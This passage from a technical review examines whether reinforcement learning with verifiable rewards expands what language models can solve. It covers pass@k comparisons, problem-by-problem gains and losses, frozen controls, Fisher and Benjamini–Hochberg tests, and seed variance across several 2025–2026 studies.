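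The puzzle results support both sides, depending on the task. With one attempt, ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-colouring puzzles and its base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest budget tested. These three are the best candidates for new ability, although some of ProRL's lead may still come from formatting. ProRL had trained on data from Reasoning Gym and had learned the expected answer format. The base model's answers to two of the three tasks needed cleaning up before the grader could read them.

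Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer version of the distillation comparison. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, using either supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions) or reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning copy scored 40.8% with one attempt per problem, and the supervised copy scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised copy scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the reinforcement-learning copy 55.2%. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six test sets, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

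### Why a falling total can hide new solutions

In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues published the strongest challenge to Yue and colleagues' interpretation, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@256 falls but attribute the drop to which problems training concentrates on. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers per problem in each pass. After the fifth pass, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while the score on MATH-500 stalled near 72%. By the end, the model got at least seven of eight answers right on 64.3% of the training problems, up from 16.0%.

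More training on problems that the model already solves at least one time in twenty barely raises pass@256. If a problem has solve rate p, a small increase in p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. For k = 256, this multiplier is 256 when p is close to zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and 0.0005 when p is 5%. But the training can still make rare solutions to other problems rarer. Between the fifth and the last training pass, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

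Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 711 of 976 held-out problems and missed 265. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them but no longer solved 152 of the original 711, so its total had fallen by 114 problems, or 11.7 percentage points. The total would have fallen by the same amount if the model had gained no problems and lost 114, so a drop in pass@256 cannot show that a model learned nothing new.

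The comparison also doesn't show that the 38 gains are real. The trained model solved 21 of them exactly once in 256 attempts. If training had left the solve rate of such a problem unchanged, the single success would have been just as likely to occur in the base model's 256 attempts, so it is very weak evidence of a gain. With five successes, the probability that all of them would fall in the trained model's attempts by luck is about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains meet that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Chen and colleagues relied on this calculation to allow for noise. A second test of the base model would have shown directly how many of the 265 problems it solves again.

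In one experiment, the model trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed. The algorithm could still learn from these problems because it gave each wrong answer its own penalty. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two difficult test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates.

Chen and colleagues read this as proof that RLVR can expand what a model solves, but more varied output could also explain it. With no correct answers to copy, the model can only move away from the wrong answers it tends to give. This makes its output more varied, which can raise pass@256 without any new skill, much as a higher temperature does. Many of the failed problems also weren't beyond the model. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will still fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

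The final recommended method puts most of its weight on problems with few or no successes. On Minerva, it raised pass@1 from 24.4% to 37.1% and left pass@256 practically unchanged, at 81.1% against 80.9%. The pattern was the same on OlympiadBench. Reach grew noticeably only on AIME 2025, by 3 problems out of 30, in a single training run. These results are good evidence that developers can avoid the losses, but not that they can get large gains in reach.

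### Lost access and lost ability

When a trained model stops solving a problem, it may have lost the ability to carry out the solution, or it may no longer begin with the right step. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which three or four given numbers must be combined to reach a target. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones the model was missing. They grouped solutions by their opening, the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

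Between steps 50 and 275 of training, Qwen2.5-3B's pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but its pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The average share of a puzzle's solutions that the model found in 320 attempts also fell, from 34% to 11%. The original base model had a pass@256 of only 22.8%, because fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. Training therefore appears to expand the range of puzzles the model can solve if the comparison starts from the base model, but to shrink it if the comparison starts from step 50.

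At step 275, the model failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 33 puzzles it had solved at step 50, so its solve rate on any one of them was probably below 0.15%. Zhou and Li then inserted a workable opening into the model's own failed attempts on these puzzles. The model found a solution from that opening 17.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for randomly chosen arithmetic continuations. With no opening inserted, it never found a solution.

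The same happened across the whole test. Training made the model better at finishing solutions with a chosen opening, but the model stopped starting many of them. At step 50, it reached such a solution 0.9% of the time unaided and 11.3% of the time when given the opening. At step 275, the figures were 1.8% and 21.2%.

In Countdown, an opening does reveal much of the solution, since only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain. On ordinary mathematics problems, hundreds remain, so the model has more chances to go wrong after a good start. Zhou and Li gave a trained model opening calculations that its base model had used but the trained model no longer did. The trained model still reached correct answers 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500. These sets are fairly easy, so the result may not hold for olympiad problems.

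Lost access matters in practice because a user who doesn't know the right opening can't solve the problem with either kind of model. But lost access is easier to repair than lost ability. Zhou and Li blended some of the final model's layers with the same layers from step 50, which raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

Other training pipelines seem to avoid the problem. The Allen Institute fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on worked answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied RLVR. During this last stage, the model's average pass@1 over six mathematics sets rose from 50.8% to 61.3%, and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%.

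### Evidence of new skills

The clearest example of a model learning something it couldn't do before comes from Sun and colleagues, in September 2025. To get problems that could not have been in any model's pre-training data, they adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for it with two kinds of instruction. One reads and removes the colour at the front of the tape, and the other adds a colour at the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

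Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures put its average solve rate on this family of puzzles below about 0.02%. Ordinary RLVR made no progress because no answer earned a reward.

Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of unit tests that its program passed. The model improved at first but soon levelled off, and almost none of its programs passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all of the test puzzles.

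The model went from no solutions in 12,800 attempts to complete success, which is hard to describe as making existing solutions slightly likelier. The theoretical argument assumes that the model learns only from complete solutions, but partial credit let it improve on programs that passed some of the tests until complete solutions became likely enough to sample. Each step may still have reweighted what the model could already write, but if many small reweightings add up to a working method that the base model never produced, it seems reasonable to call the result a new skill.

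The same partial credit never produced a complete solution on a harder family from the same game. Practice on easier puzzles, used instead of partial credit, worked only if those puzzles called for similar reasoning. Practice on pattern matching prepared the model for the target family, but equally difficult practice on treating colours as binary numbers did not. The training and test puzzles also came from the same template, so the 100% score shows mastery of only one kind of puzzle.

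A second experiment tested how far such learning carries over. The model trained on programs that simulate bouncing balls, with a separate set of problems for each complication, such as gravity or a moving box. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications it had only practised separately, up from nearly none. It solved less than 10% of the hardest versions of the familiar problems and still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different idea.

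Tool use might also help a model solve new problems, because each search can bring back information that the model didn't have. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* measures this with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of searching. T matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality, and repeating the first search won't help.

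The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 questions and tested it with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches. On 100 film-director questions, the number solved rose from 77 to 81, because the trained model solved five that the base model had not and missed one that the base model had solved. The base model led slightly at k = 1 and the trained model led at k = 64, the reverse of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

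The paper treats this as discovering solutions outside the base model's reach "at any sampling budget". Sixty-four failures can't support that, since they are compatible with a solve rate of more than 4%. Chance would produce a split of five to one, or a more uneven one, 22% of the time. A set of comparison questions had the same split. Chance would produce the combined split of ten to two, or a more uneven one, only about 4% of the time, but that result still rests on just 12 changed questions. On MATH-500, where the model had no tools and no training, it gained three problems and lost three.

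Its analysis of how the agent improved also fits the opposite view. The trained agent mostly used search strategies like the base model's and got better at drawing the answer from the results. The paper calls this reweighting and says it works only if the base model already uses a successful strategy occasionally. Under the paper's strict definition, which allows unlimited samples, this counts as greater efficiency rather than expansion.

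The experiment shows that learning from worked solutions doesn't always help a model solve more problems. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions became able to solve three more film-director questions but could no longer solve seven others. Its 64 attempts at a question used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, down from 40. Imitation seems to help a model solve new problems only when the examples are varied or teach it something it didn't know.

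### How far small models speak for frontier ones

None of these studies compares a frontier model with its own base model. The last column of the table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on a problem's solve rate when every attempt has failed.

| Study | Parameters | Training length | Attempts per problem | Highest plausible solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7–32 billion | 450 steps in their own runs | 128–1,024 | 2.3–0.3% |
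| Wu and colleagues | 1–14 billion | 300 steps in one run; released models | 256–16,384 | 1.2–0.02% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 140 steps | 256 | 1.2% |
| Zhou and Li | 3 billion | 275 steps | 320 | 0.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 billion | More than 450 steps | 128 | 2.3% |
| *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* | 7 billion | 1,000 steps | 64 | 4.6% |

Step counts are a poor measure of training length because the number of answers sampled per step varies so much. Chen and colleagues' 140 steps used more than a million sampled answers, while Yue and colleagues' 450 used fewer than half a million. The agent's 1,000 steps used only about 16,000. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model from early 2025 trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 10,400 steps and over five million sampled answers. An experiment that stops after a few hundred steps can miss a skill that takes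 longer to appear. Sun and colleagues, for example, would have reported a failure if they had stopped 400 steps after switching rewards.

The effect of model size is unclear. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems its base model had solved, while the 7-billion-parameter models lost 2–3% and the 14-billion-parameter models about 1%. Larger models may retain their abilities better, but these models were also trained differently. The larger base models also solved over 80% of the problems, including nearly all the mathematics, which left few new problems for the trained models to solve.

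Many of the results also rest on Qwen2.5 and test sets that it had probably seen, such as MATH-500 and AIME 2024. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts because it has partly memorized the answer, losing that success is little evidence of a change in reasoning. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing with Llama and on newer programming problems, so memorization can't be the whole explanation, but it may still exaggerate how much the Qwen base models could solve.

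Frontier developers can give partial credit, let models use tools over many turns, and mix reinforcement learning with distillation. Yue and colleagues suggest longer training and interaction with an environment as ways to exceed the base model's limits. Their results are good evidence about short RLVR runs with a simple right-or-wrong reward, but they reveal little about what reinforcement learning can do at its best.

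The arithmetic carries over to models of any size. Training a model on problems it already solves some of the time adds little to its pass@256, and the total number of problems solved can fall even while the model learns to solve new ones. Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether a frontier model has learned to solve new problems, because they rarely have access to its base model. Even the developers may struggle to test this on the tasks that matter most, because a thousand attempts at a day-long programming task take far more compute than a thousand answers to a contest problem.

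## Counting problems gained and lost against an untrained copy

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, three rounds of STaR raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average solve rate on 1,163 mathematics problems from 55.0% to 60.6%. They also compared the results problem by problem and found that the model had gained 149 problems it used to get wrong more often than right, and lost 106 it used to get right. If it had gained 43 and lost none, the average would have been much the same.

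Counting gains and losses separately reveals these exchanges, but it also picks up noise. An unchanged model will solve some problems in one test but not in another, and each difference looks like a gain or a loss. Evaluators can measure how often this happens by running an untrained copy of the model, called a frozen control, through the same tests.

### Expansion, shrinkage and preservation

Mayilvahanan and colleagues sort problems by which model reached them, meaning solved them at least once in k samples.

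- Expansion is the set of problems that the trained model reached and the base model did not. The expansion rate is the size of this set divided by the number of problems in the test.
- Shrinkage is the set that the base model reached and the trained model did not, again as a share of the whole test.
- Preservation is the set that both reached. Its rate is a share of the problems the base model reached, so it shows how much of the old range survives.

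The trained model's pass@k includes both expansion and preservation, so it can rise even when shrinkage is large. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) therefore reports the percentage of problems in each set and the percentage that neither model solved. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports similar counts for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs, tested on about 300 problems with up to 256 samples each.

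| | Reached after RL | Not reached after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reached before RL | about 257 | 1 |
| Not reached before RL | 33 | 10 |

The expansion rate is 11%, the shrinkage rate 0.3% and the preservation rate 99.6%. Pass@256 rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, nearly all of it from newly solved problems, and the model lost almost none that it could solve before. Yue and colleagues found no similar pattern in their mathematics models. The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning for the task, so the table shows only what reinforcement learning added.

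### A benchmark of problems that base models fail

Small open models can solve nearly every problem in most mathematics tests within 1,024 samples, which leaves few problems that a trained model could newly solve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built MATH-Beyond to fix this. They started with 53,682 problems from two public training collections. They removed multiple-choice questions, problems with figures and problems whose answers were not whole numbers, which left 34,515 and avoided many of the grader errors they had found.

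They then kept only problems that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had failed 16 times, and took a random sample of those. Two stronger OpenAI models attempted each sampled problem, and the problem stayed if at least one of them reproduced the reference answer. After a check for exact copies of known test problems, 184 problems were left.

Finally, 21 models attempted each problem 1,024 times, which took more than 20,000 hours on A100 processors. The benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed. It includes 41 problems that all 11 base models failed. The problems aren't especially hard for people, judging by GPT-5's ratings, which had a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

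To measure expansion, researchers take the problems their own base model failed and count how many the trained version solves. This count can't show shrinkage, because the base model solved none of those problems. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list how many of the 181 problems each model failed, so readers can find the losses by subtraction.

| Trained model | Failed by its base model | Gained | Expansion rate | Lost | Reached, before → after |
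|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 115 | 9 | 7.8% | 31 | 66 → 44 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 115 | 11 | 9.6% | 38 | 66 → 39 |
| DeepScaleR | 115 | 6 | 5.2% | 33 | 66 → 39 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 99 | 21 | 21.2% | 25 | 82 → 78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 112 | 66 | 58.9% | 21 | 69 → 114 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116 | 77 | 66.4% | 13 | 65 → 129 |

Reinforcement learning produced the first four models, and the two Qwen3 models learned mainly from a stronger model's worked solutions. The second version of ProRL has a slightly better expansion rate than the first, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues read this as a small benefit of longer training. But when losses are also counted, the second version reached five fewer of the 181 problems than the first.

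The benchmark also has no frozen control, and some of the gains must be chance. Suppose a problem has solve rate p and nobody trains the model. It will seem to be a gain if all k samples fail in the first test and at least one succeeds in the second. The probability of this is

(1 − p)^k × [1 − (1 − p)^k] = pass@2k − pass@k

So the expected number of false gains is the number of extra problems the base model would solve with twice as many attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that most models' scores rise steadily with each doubling of attempts, levelling off slightly near 1,024. Going from 1 attempt to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so if the small DeepSeek model climbed evenly to its 66 problems, each doubling added six or seven, and an untrained copy would appear to gain about as many.

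This estimate is rough, but it is close to the 6, 9 and 11 problems gained by DeepScaleR and ProRL, so those gains may be due to chance. Skywork gained 21 problems, well above the roughly eight expected by chance. However, its base model was used to screen the problems, which biases the benchmark in favour of any other model. The gains of the Qwen3 models are far too large to be due to chance, and so are the 31 to 38 losses of the three smallest models.

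### What an untrained copy gains

Xu and colleagues measured false gains directly. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small number of added ones. Before training and after each round, they sampled 128 answers to every test problem. They measured expansion on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. The 2026 contest took place after the model's training data cutoff.

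They also tested the untrained model twice. It failed to solve 25 of the 60 problems in the first test, then solved 7 of those 25 in the second. That is an expansion rate of 28% without any training.

One of the seven problems is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The untrained model tends to divide by 2^15 − 1, which leaves out the empty subset, instead of 2^15. It got the problem right once in its second 128 answers, and 49 times in 128 after distillation. A rule that requires only one correct answer counts both results as expansion.

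Requiring two correct answers doesn't solve the problem, even though all seven false gains rested on a single one. Every training run in the study began with its own test of the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues had 11 such tests on AIME, which form 110 ordered pairs with one test as "before" and another as "after". The table shows the false expansion rates.

| Correct answers required | First pair of tests | Average over 110 pairs | Highest of the 110 |
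|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

With one correct answer required, STaR had an expansion rate of 32.0%, and three runs of majority-vote fine-tuning had rates between 16.7% and 36.4%. These rates are all within the untrained model's range. Only distillation, at 54.5% to 66.7%, was clearly above it.

A few extra tests of the untrained model aren't enough to estimate the false rate reliably. Depending on which four of the 11 tests they used, Xu and colleagues would have estimated it at between 2.2% and 9.8% for two correct answers. They needed nine tests to stay within two percentage points of the full result. They also calculated the rate from the estimated solve rates and got 4.4%. They warn that this is too optimistic because the calculation treats a problem with no recorded successes as impossible.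 But the 95% interval around the measured 5.8% runs from 3.8% to 7.8%, so the two figures aren't clearly different. The calculation also doesn't reduce the testing needed, because it takes its solve rates from all 11 tests.

### A separate test for each problem

Xu and colleagues test each problem for improvement instead of choosing a threshold. They first pool the 11 tests of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 answers per problem. This leaves only 10 of the 60 problems unsolved, compared with 25 in a single test. They compare every trained model with this same baseline.

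Next, they use Fisher's exact test to ask how easily chance could explain the trained model's successes. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 answers and the trained model solved it twice in 128. If the two models were equally good, the two correct answers could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536. The probability that both would fall in the trained model's share is

(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) = 0.0069

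The probability is 0.083 for one correct answer and 0.0006 for three. The large baseline makes the test far more sensitive. With a single 128-answer baseline, the trained model would have needed seven correct answers for similarly strong evidence.

The last step corrects for running 60 tests. At a 5% cutoff, chance alone could produce about three false alarms. Xu and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the problems reported as improved. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 60 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank j whose probability is at most 0.05 × j/60, and reports the first j problems. A problem with two successes against none has a probability of 0.0069, which is above the threshold for rank 8 (0.0067) but below the threshold for rank 9 (0.0075), so it passes only if the procedure reports at least nine problems.

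A method that improves on many problems thus gets a more lenient cutoff for its borderline ones, which might favour distillation. Xu and colleagues checked this by applying a fixed cutoff of 1% to every method, and the comparison hardly changed.

They also checked the procedure on the untrained model by treating each of the 11 tests in turn as the result after training, and found no improvements in any of them. With only 11 tests, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 24%, so this is good evidence that the method works but not a guarantee.

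### Distillation compared with self-training

Xu and colleagues used this test to compare several training methods that drew on the same stream of problems. The fine-tuning methods also kept similar numbers of worked answers per round, but they selected those answers differently. One kept answers that agreed with a majority vote, and STaR kept those that matched the reference answer. Distillation also checked against the reference answer, but used solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. Another method used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The three right-hand columns count the AIME problems that improved.

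| Training | Change in average score | Never solved in 1,408 (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12 problems) | Solved more often (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote as reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation, run 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
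| Distillation, run 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation, run 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Untrained copy | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved rarely or never, while self-training improved 0 to 2. The gap may be wider, because more than a third of the distilled models' answers ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong.

Distillation also raised the average score much more, so it might have reached more of the rarely solved problems simply because it improved everything. A regression suggests that overall improvement isn't the full explanation. STaR multiplied the odds of success on rarely solved problems by about three times as much as on the others, and distillation's extra boost on those problems was nearly seven times larger than STaR's. Xu and colleagues describe self-training as lifting all problems evenly, which doesn't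 quite fit the STaR figure.

The comparison is inconclusive on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Over all runs, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, and a gap that large would arise by chance 35% of the time. Only these ten are real candidates for expansion, so the experiment shows that a stronger teacher helps a model with problems it already solved occasionally, but not that it helps with new ones. Xu and colleagues also write that no self-trained model got more than one of 128 answers right on any of the ten. This contradicts the two improvements in the table, because one correct answer is too few to pass the test.

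The experiment was small, with one model family and about 270 training updates, compared with thousands in a large reinforcement-learning run. The training problems were also much easier than AIME (STaR could use about 90% of them), so self-training had little chance of teaching anything that AIME's hardest problems require.

### Problems that training loses

AIME can't show losses, because Qwen3-8B reliably solved only 8 of the 60 problems. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second test from MATH training problems that the model solved about half the time. They counted a problem as lost if its solve rate fell from at least 50% to below 41%, and as gained if it rose from below 50% to at least 59%. These cutoffs are about two standard errors from 50%, where one standard error is √(0.25/128), or 4.4 percentage points.

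| 1,163 problems | Gained | Lost | Lost by more than 23.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 58 |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 60 |
| Untrained copy, typical result | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The losses are far too many to be due to chance. In 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points, yet more than half of the losses were larger than that. A stricter rule, which ignores the 325 problems with starting solve rates between 41% and 59%, leaves 53 losses for STaR, 55 for majority vote and none for the untrained copy.

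One lost problem is to find the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The model was right in 104 of 128 answers before majority-vote training and in 8 of 128 afterwards. In an answer that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the trained model still correctly converts 199 to 11000111, but then counts six ones instead of five. Further training would probably make this worse, because most of the model's answers are now wrong.

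A loss in this sense is milder than shrinkage. The model still solves the binary problem about 6% of the time, so the problem counts as preserved with 128 samples. The test also includes many problems with solve rates near 50%, where a change is easiest to see, and many of these were probably in the model's pre-training data. The losses therefore don't give a general rate of forgetting.

Distillation appeared to lose even more problems (177), but Xu and colleagues exclude that count. After one round, 65.3% of the distilled model's answers hit the 2,048-token limit, up from 16.5%. Accuracy among finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although these tend to come from easier problems.

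None of this would have been visible with one answer per problem. Judged that way, the untrained copy gained 100 of the 1,163 problems and lost 120, even at the setting that should remove randomness. The main cause seems to be that servers process requests in groups, and the grouping affects tiny rounding errors that can change which token the model picks. Xu and colleagues found that 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two tests when they sent 64 requests at once, compared with four when they sent one at a time.

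### Paired tests, and how many problems they need

Many studies have no frozen control but do publish how many problems a model gained and lost. Readers can still use a simple paired test to check whether the difference between the two counts is more than luck. If training changed nothing, each problem that switched was equally likely to switch in either direction.

| Gained | Lost | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
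|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 24 | 9 | 1.4% |
| 29 | 5 | 0.004% |

The first row matches *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports that a model trained with a new method solved three AIME 2025 problems that the base model missed, and missed none that the base model solved. That count alone is weak evidence for expansion. But the trained model produced 15 correct answers to the three problems, which is harder to attribute to luck than one correct answer to each.

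The last two rows come from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which studies whether practice on puzzles helps with mathematics. With 32 samples on each of 100 olympiad problems, the final model solved 29 problems that its base model had missed and missed 5 that the base model had solved. Part of the training was supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the model at the end of that stage, the final model gained 24 problems and lost 9. This is still good evidence of a net gain from the later training, but 32 failures are compatible with a solve rate of up to about 9%, so the earlier model may already have been able to solve many of the 24.

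The coin-toss test measures only the net change, so a model that truly gained 50 problems and truly lost 50 others would look unchanged. Yang's measure of how much newly solved problems contribute to pass@1 has the same limitation. Yang adds up the trained model's solve rates on the problems its base model always got wrong, then subtracts the base model's solve rates on the problems the trained model always got wrong. Chance affects both sums alike and so cancels out, but real losses also cancel real gains. Yang therefore sampled more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. Only about five of them (3.5%) were confirmed as real gains.

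A paired test of average scores uses more information than a count of problems gained and lost, because it accounts for how much each solve rate changed. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts the base model's solve rate from the trained model's. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of problems.

The number of problems such a test needs depends on the size of the gain. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per problem, the standard error of the paired difference was usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the average score and N is the number of problems. An evaluator therefore needs about 7.8 × p(1 − p)/d² problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain d at the 5% level. On MATH-500, most of this noise came from randomness in the answers,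 which can be reduced by sampling more answers per problem. The right-hand column assumes that this randomness contributes twice as much to the standard error as the choice of problems does, which is roughly what Wang found on MATH-500.

| True gain, for scores near 50% | Problems needed, one answer each | Problems needed, 16 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 49 |
| 5 points | 784 | 196 |
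| 3 points | 2,178 | 545 |

A single AIME contest, with 30 problems, is too small to detect even a ten-point gain. Models that share a starting point can be easier to tell apart. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same version of a model. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each problem's results over five successive versions raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

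Counting gains and losses takes more data than comparing averages, because only problems near the line between solved and unsolved can switch. In a pilot with 112 problems, Xu and colleagues saw 24 switches. They needed about 249 switches for each method to detect the difference they expected between STaR and majority voting, so the final test had 1,163 problems.

### How many published gains survive repeated tests

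Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested many published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on the small contests and three on the larger sets. Ten of the models came from further reinforcement learning on small DeepSeek models distilled from R1. The researchers judged that only one of the ten, DeepScaleR, had improved robustly. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but the re-tests confirmed none of them. Two of the ten were trained mainly to give shorter answers, so nobody expected them to score higher.

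The table shows average scores for some of the 1.5-billion-parameter models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 | 51.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 55.5 |

The verdict on FastCuRL, which did as well as DeepScaleR on the two larger tests, seems too harsh. Its gain of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is within the range of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. The published spreads imply a standard error of about 2 points for the difference, so the gain is nearly four standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspected overfitting because the improvement was smaller on AIME 2025, but with 30 problems in each contest, the smaller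 improvement could also be luck.

Reinforcement learning worked better on base models that had not gone through distillation. Three methods gave significant gains on Qwen2.5-Math models. The best raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, though Alibaba's fine-tuned version scored 82.9%.

Yang's later comparison of 20 released models suggests real but modest gains. Pass@1 rose by an average of 4.6 points on physics, which most of the models' training had barely included. Reliability improved in all 16 models whose starting versions could finish nearly all their answers, and the improvement was clear in 12 of them. Open-RS3 again showed no measurable change, with a difference of 0.3 points.

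### Repeating the training itself

Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, which has its own sources of randomness, such as the order of the problems and the answers the model samples. Researchers can show that a particular model improved by testing it well, but to show that a method improves models, they have to train several with different random seeds.

The effect of the seed varies widely between experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning for code three times per setting. Scores had a standard deviation of at most half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to about one point for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, three runs that differed only in seed were up to 7.7 points apart. The largest effect of any change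 the study tested was smaller, at 6.3 points. The paper estimates that confirming that effect would take about 11 runs per version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports withdrawing an earlier draft's claim that training could not teach an agent to click a particular filter on a job site. The draft had based this claim on 14 failed tries across four attempts at training. Five new runs of one of those training methods gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. With that much variation, comparing one run of each method would make a true improvement of 7.7 points look like a loss at least a third of the time.

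Pairing runs by seed also helps. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with an established method and again with a new one, using the same three seeds for both. The new method scored 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points higher on 14 benchmarks. The average gain is 3.15 points, with a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 from only three pairs. This is decent evidence that the method works on those benchmarks, but the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test problems.

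Random seeds also changed the conclusions of Xu and colleagues. On 175 of the half-solved problems, all three runs of STaR gained more problems than they lost. Majority-vote training gained 20 problems and lost 11 in its first run, which alone would have suggested that the method was beneficial, but it gained 19 and lost 29 in the second run and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third.

The version that used majority votes as a reward was even less predictable on AIME. All three runs saw the same problems in the same order and ended in endless repetition. In one run, every answer hit the token limit after a single round. In another, nearly all did after two rounds, and in the third, about three-quarters did after three. The usual warning signs are also unreliable, because in the run that failed after two rounds, the majority vote was becoming more accurate just before the model failed.

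Gains on individual problems may be more repeatable than this suggests. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that, among problems the base model solves less than about 10% of the time, independent reinforcement-learning runs tend to improve on the same ones. Some of this agreement could be an artefact, because every run's gain is calculated from the same measurement of the base model and so shares its error. With 256 answers per problem, that error is below two percentage points. Another part of the agreement comes from base models that often failed to state a final answer, which any of the runs would correct.

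## Results broken down by difficulty

A problem-by-problem comparison shows what changed, but one problem rarely provides enough evidence to explain why. Many evaluators therefore sort the problems into easy, medium and hard groups and report the gain in each. They often use these breakdowns to claim that training helps most on hard problems, or only on easy ones. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how the problems were sorted, how many are in each group, and how the model scored on each group before training.

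### How problems get their difficulty
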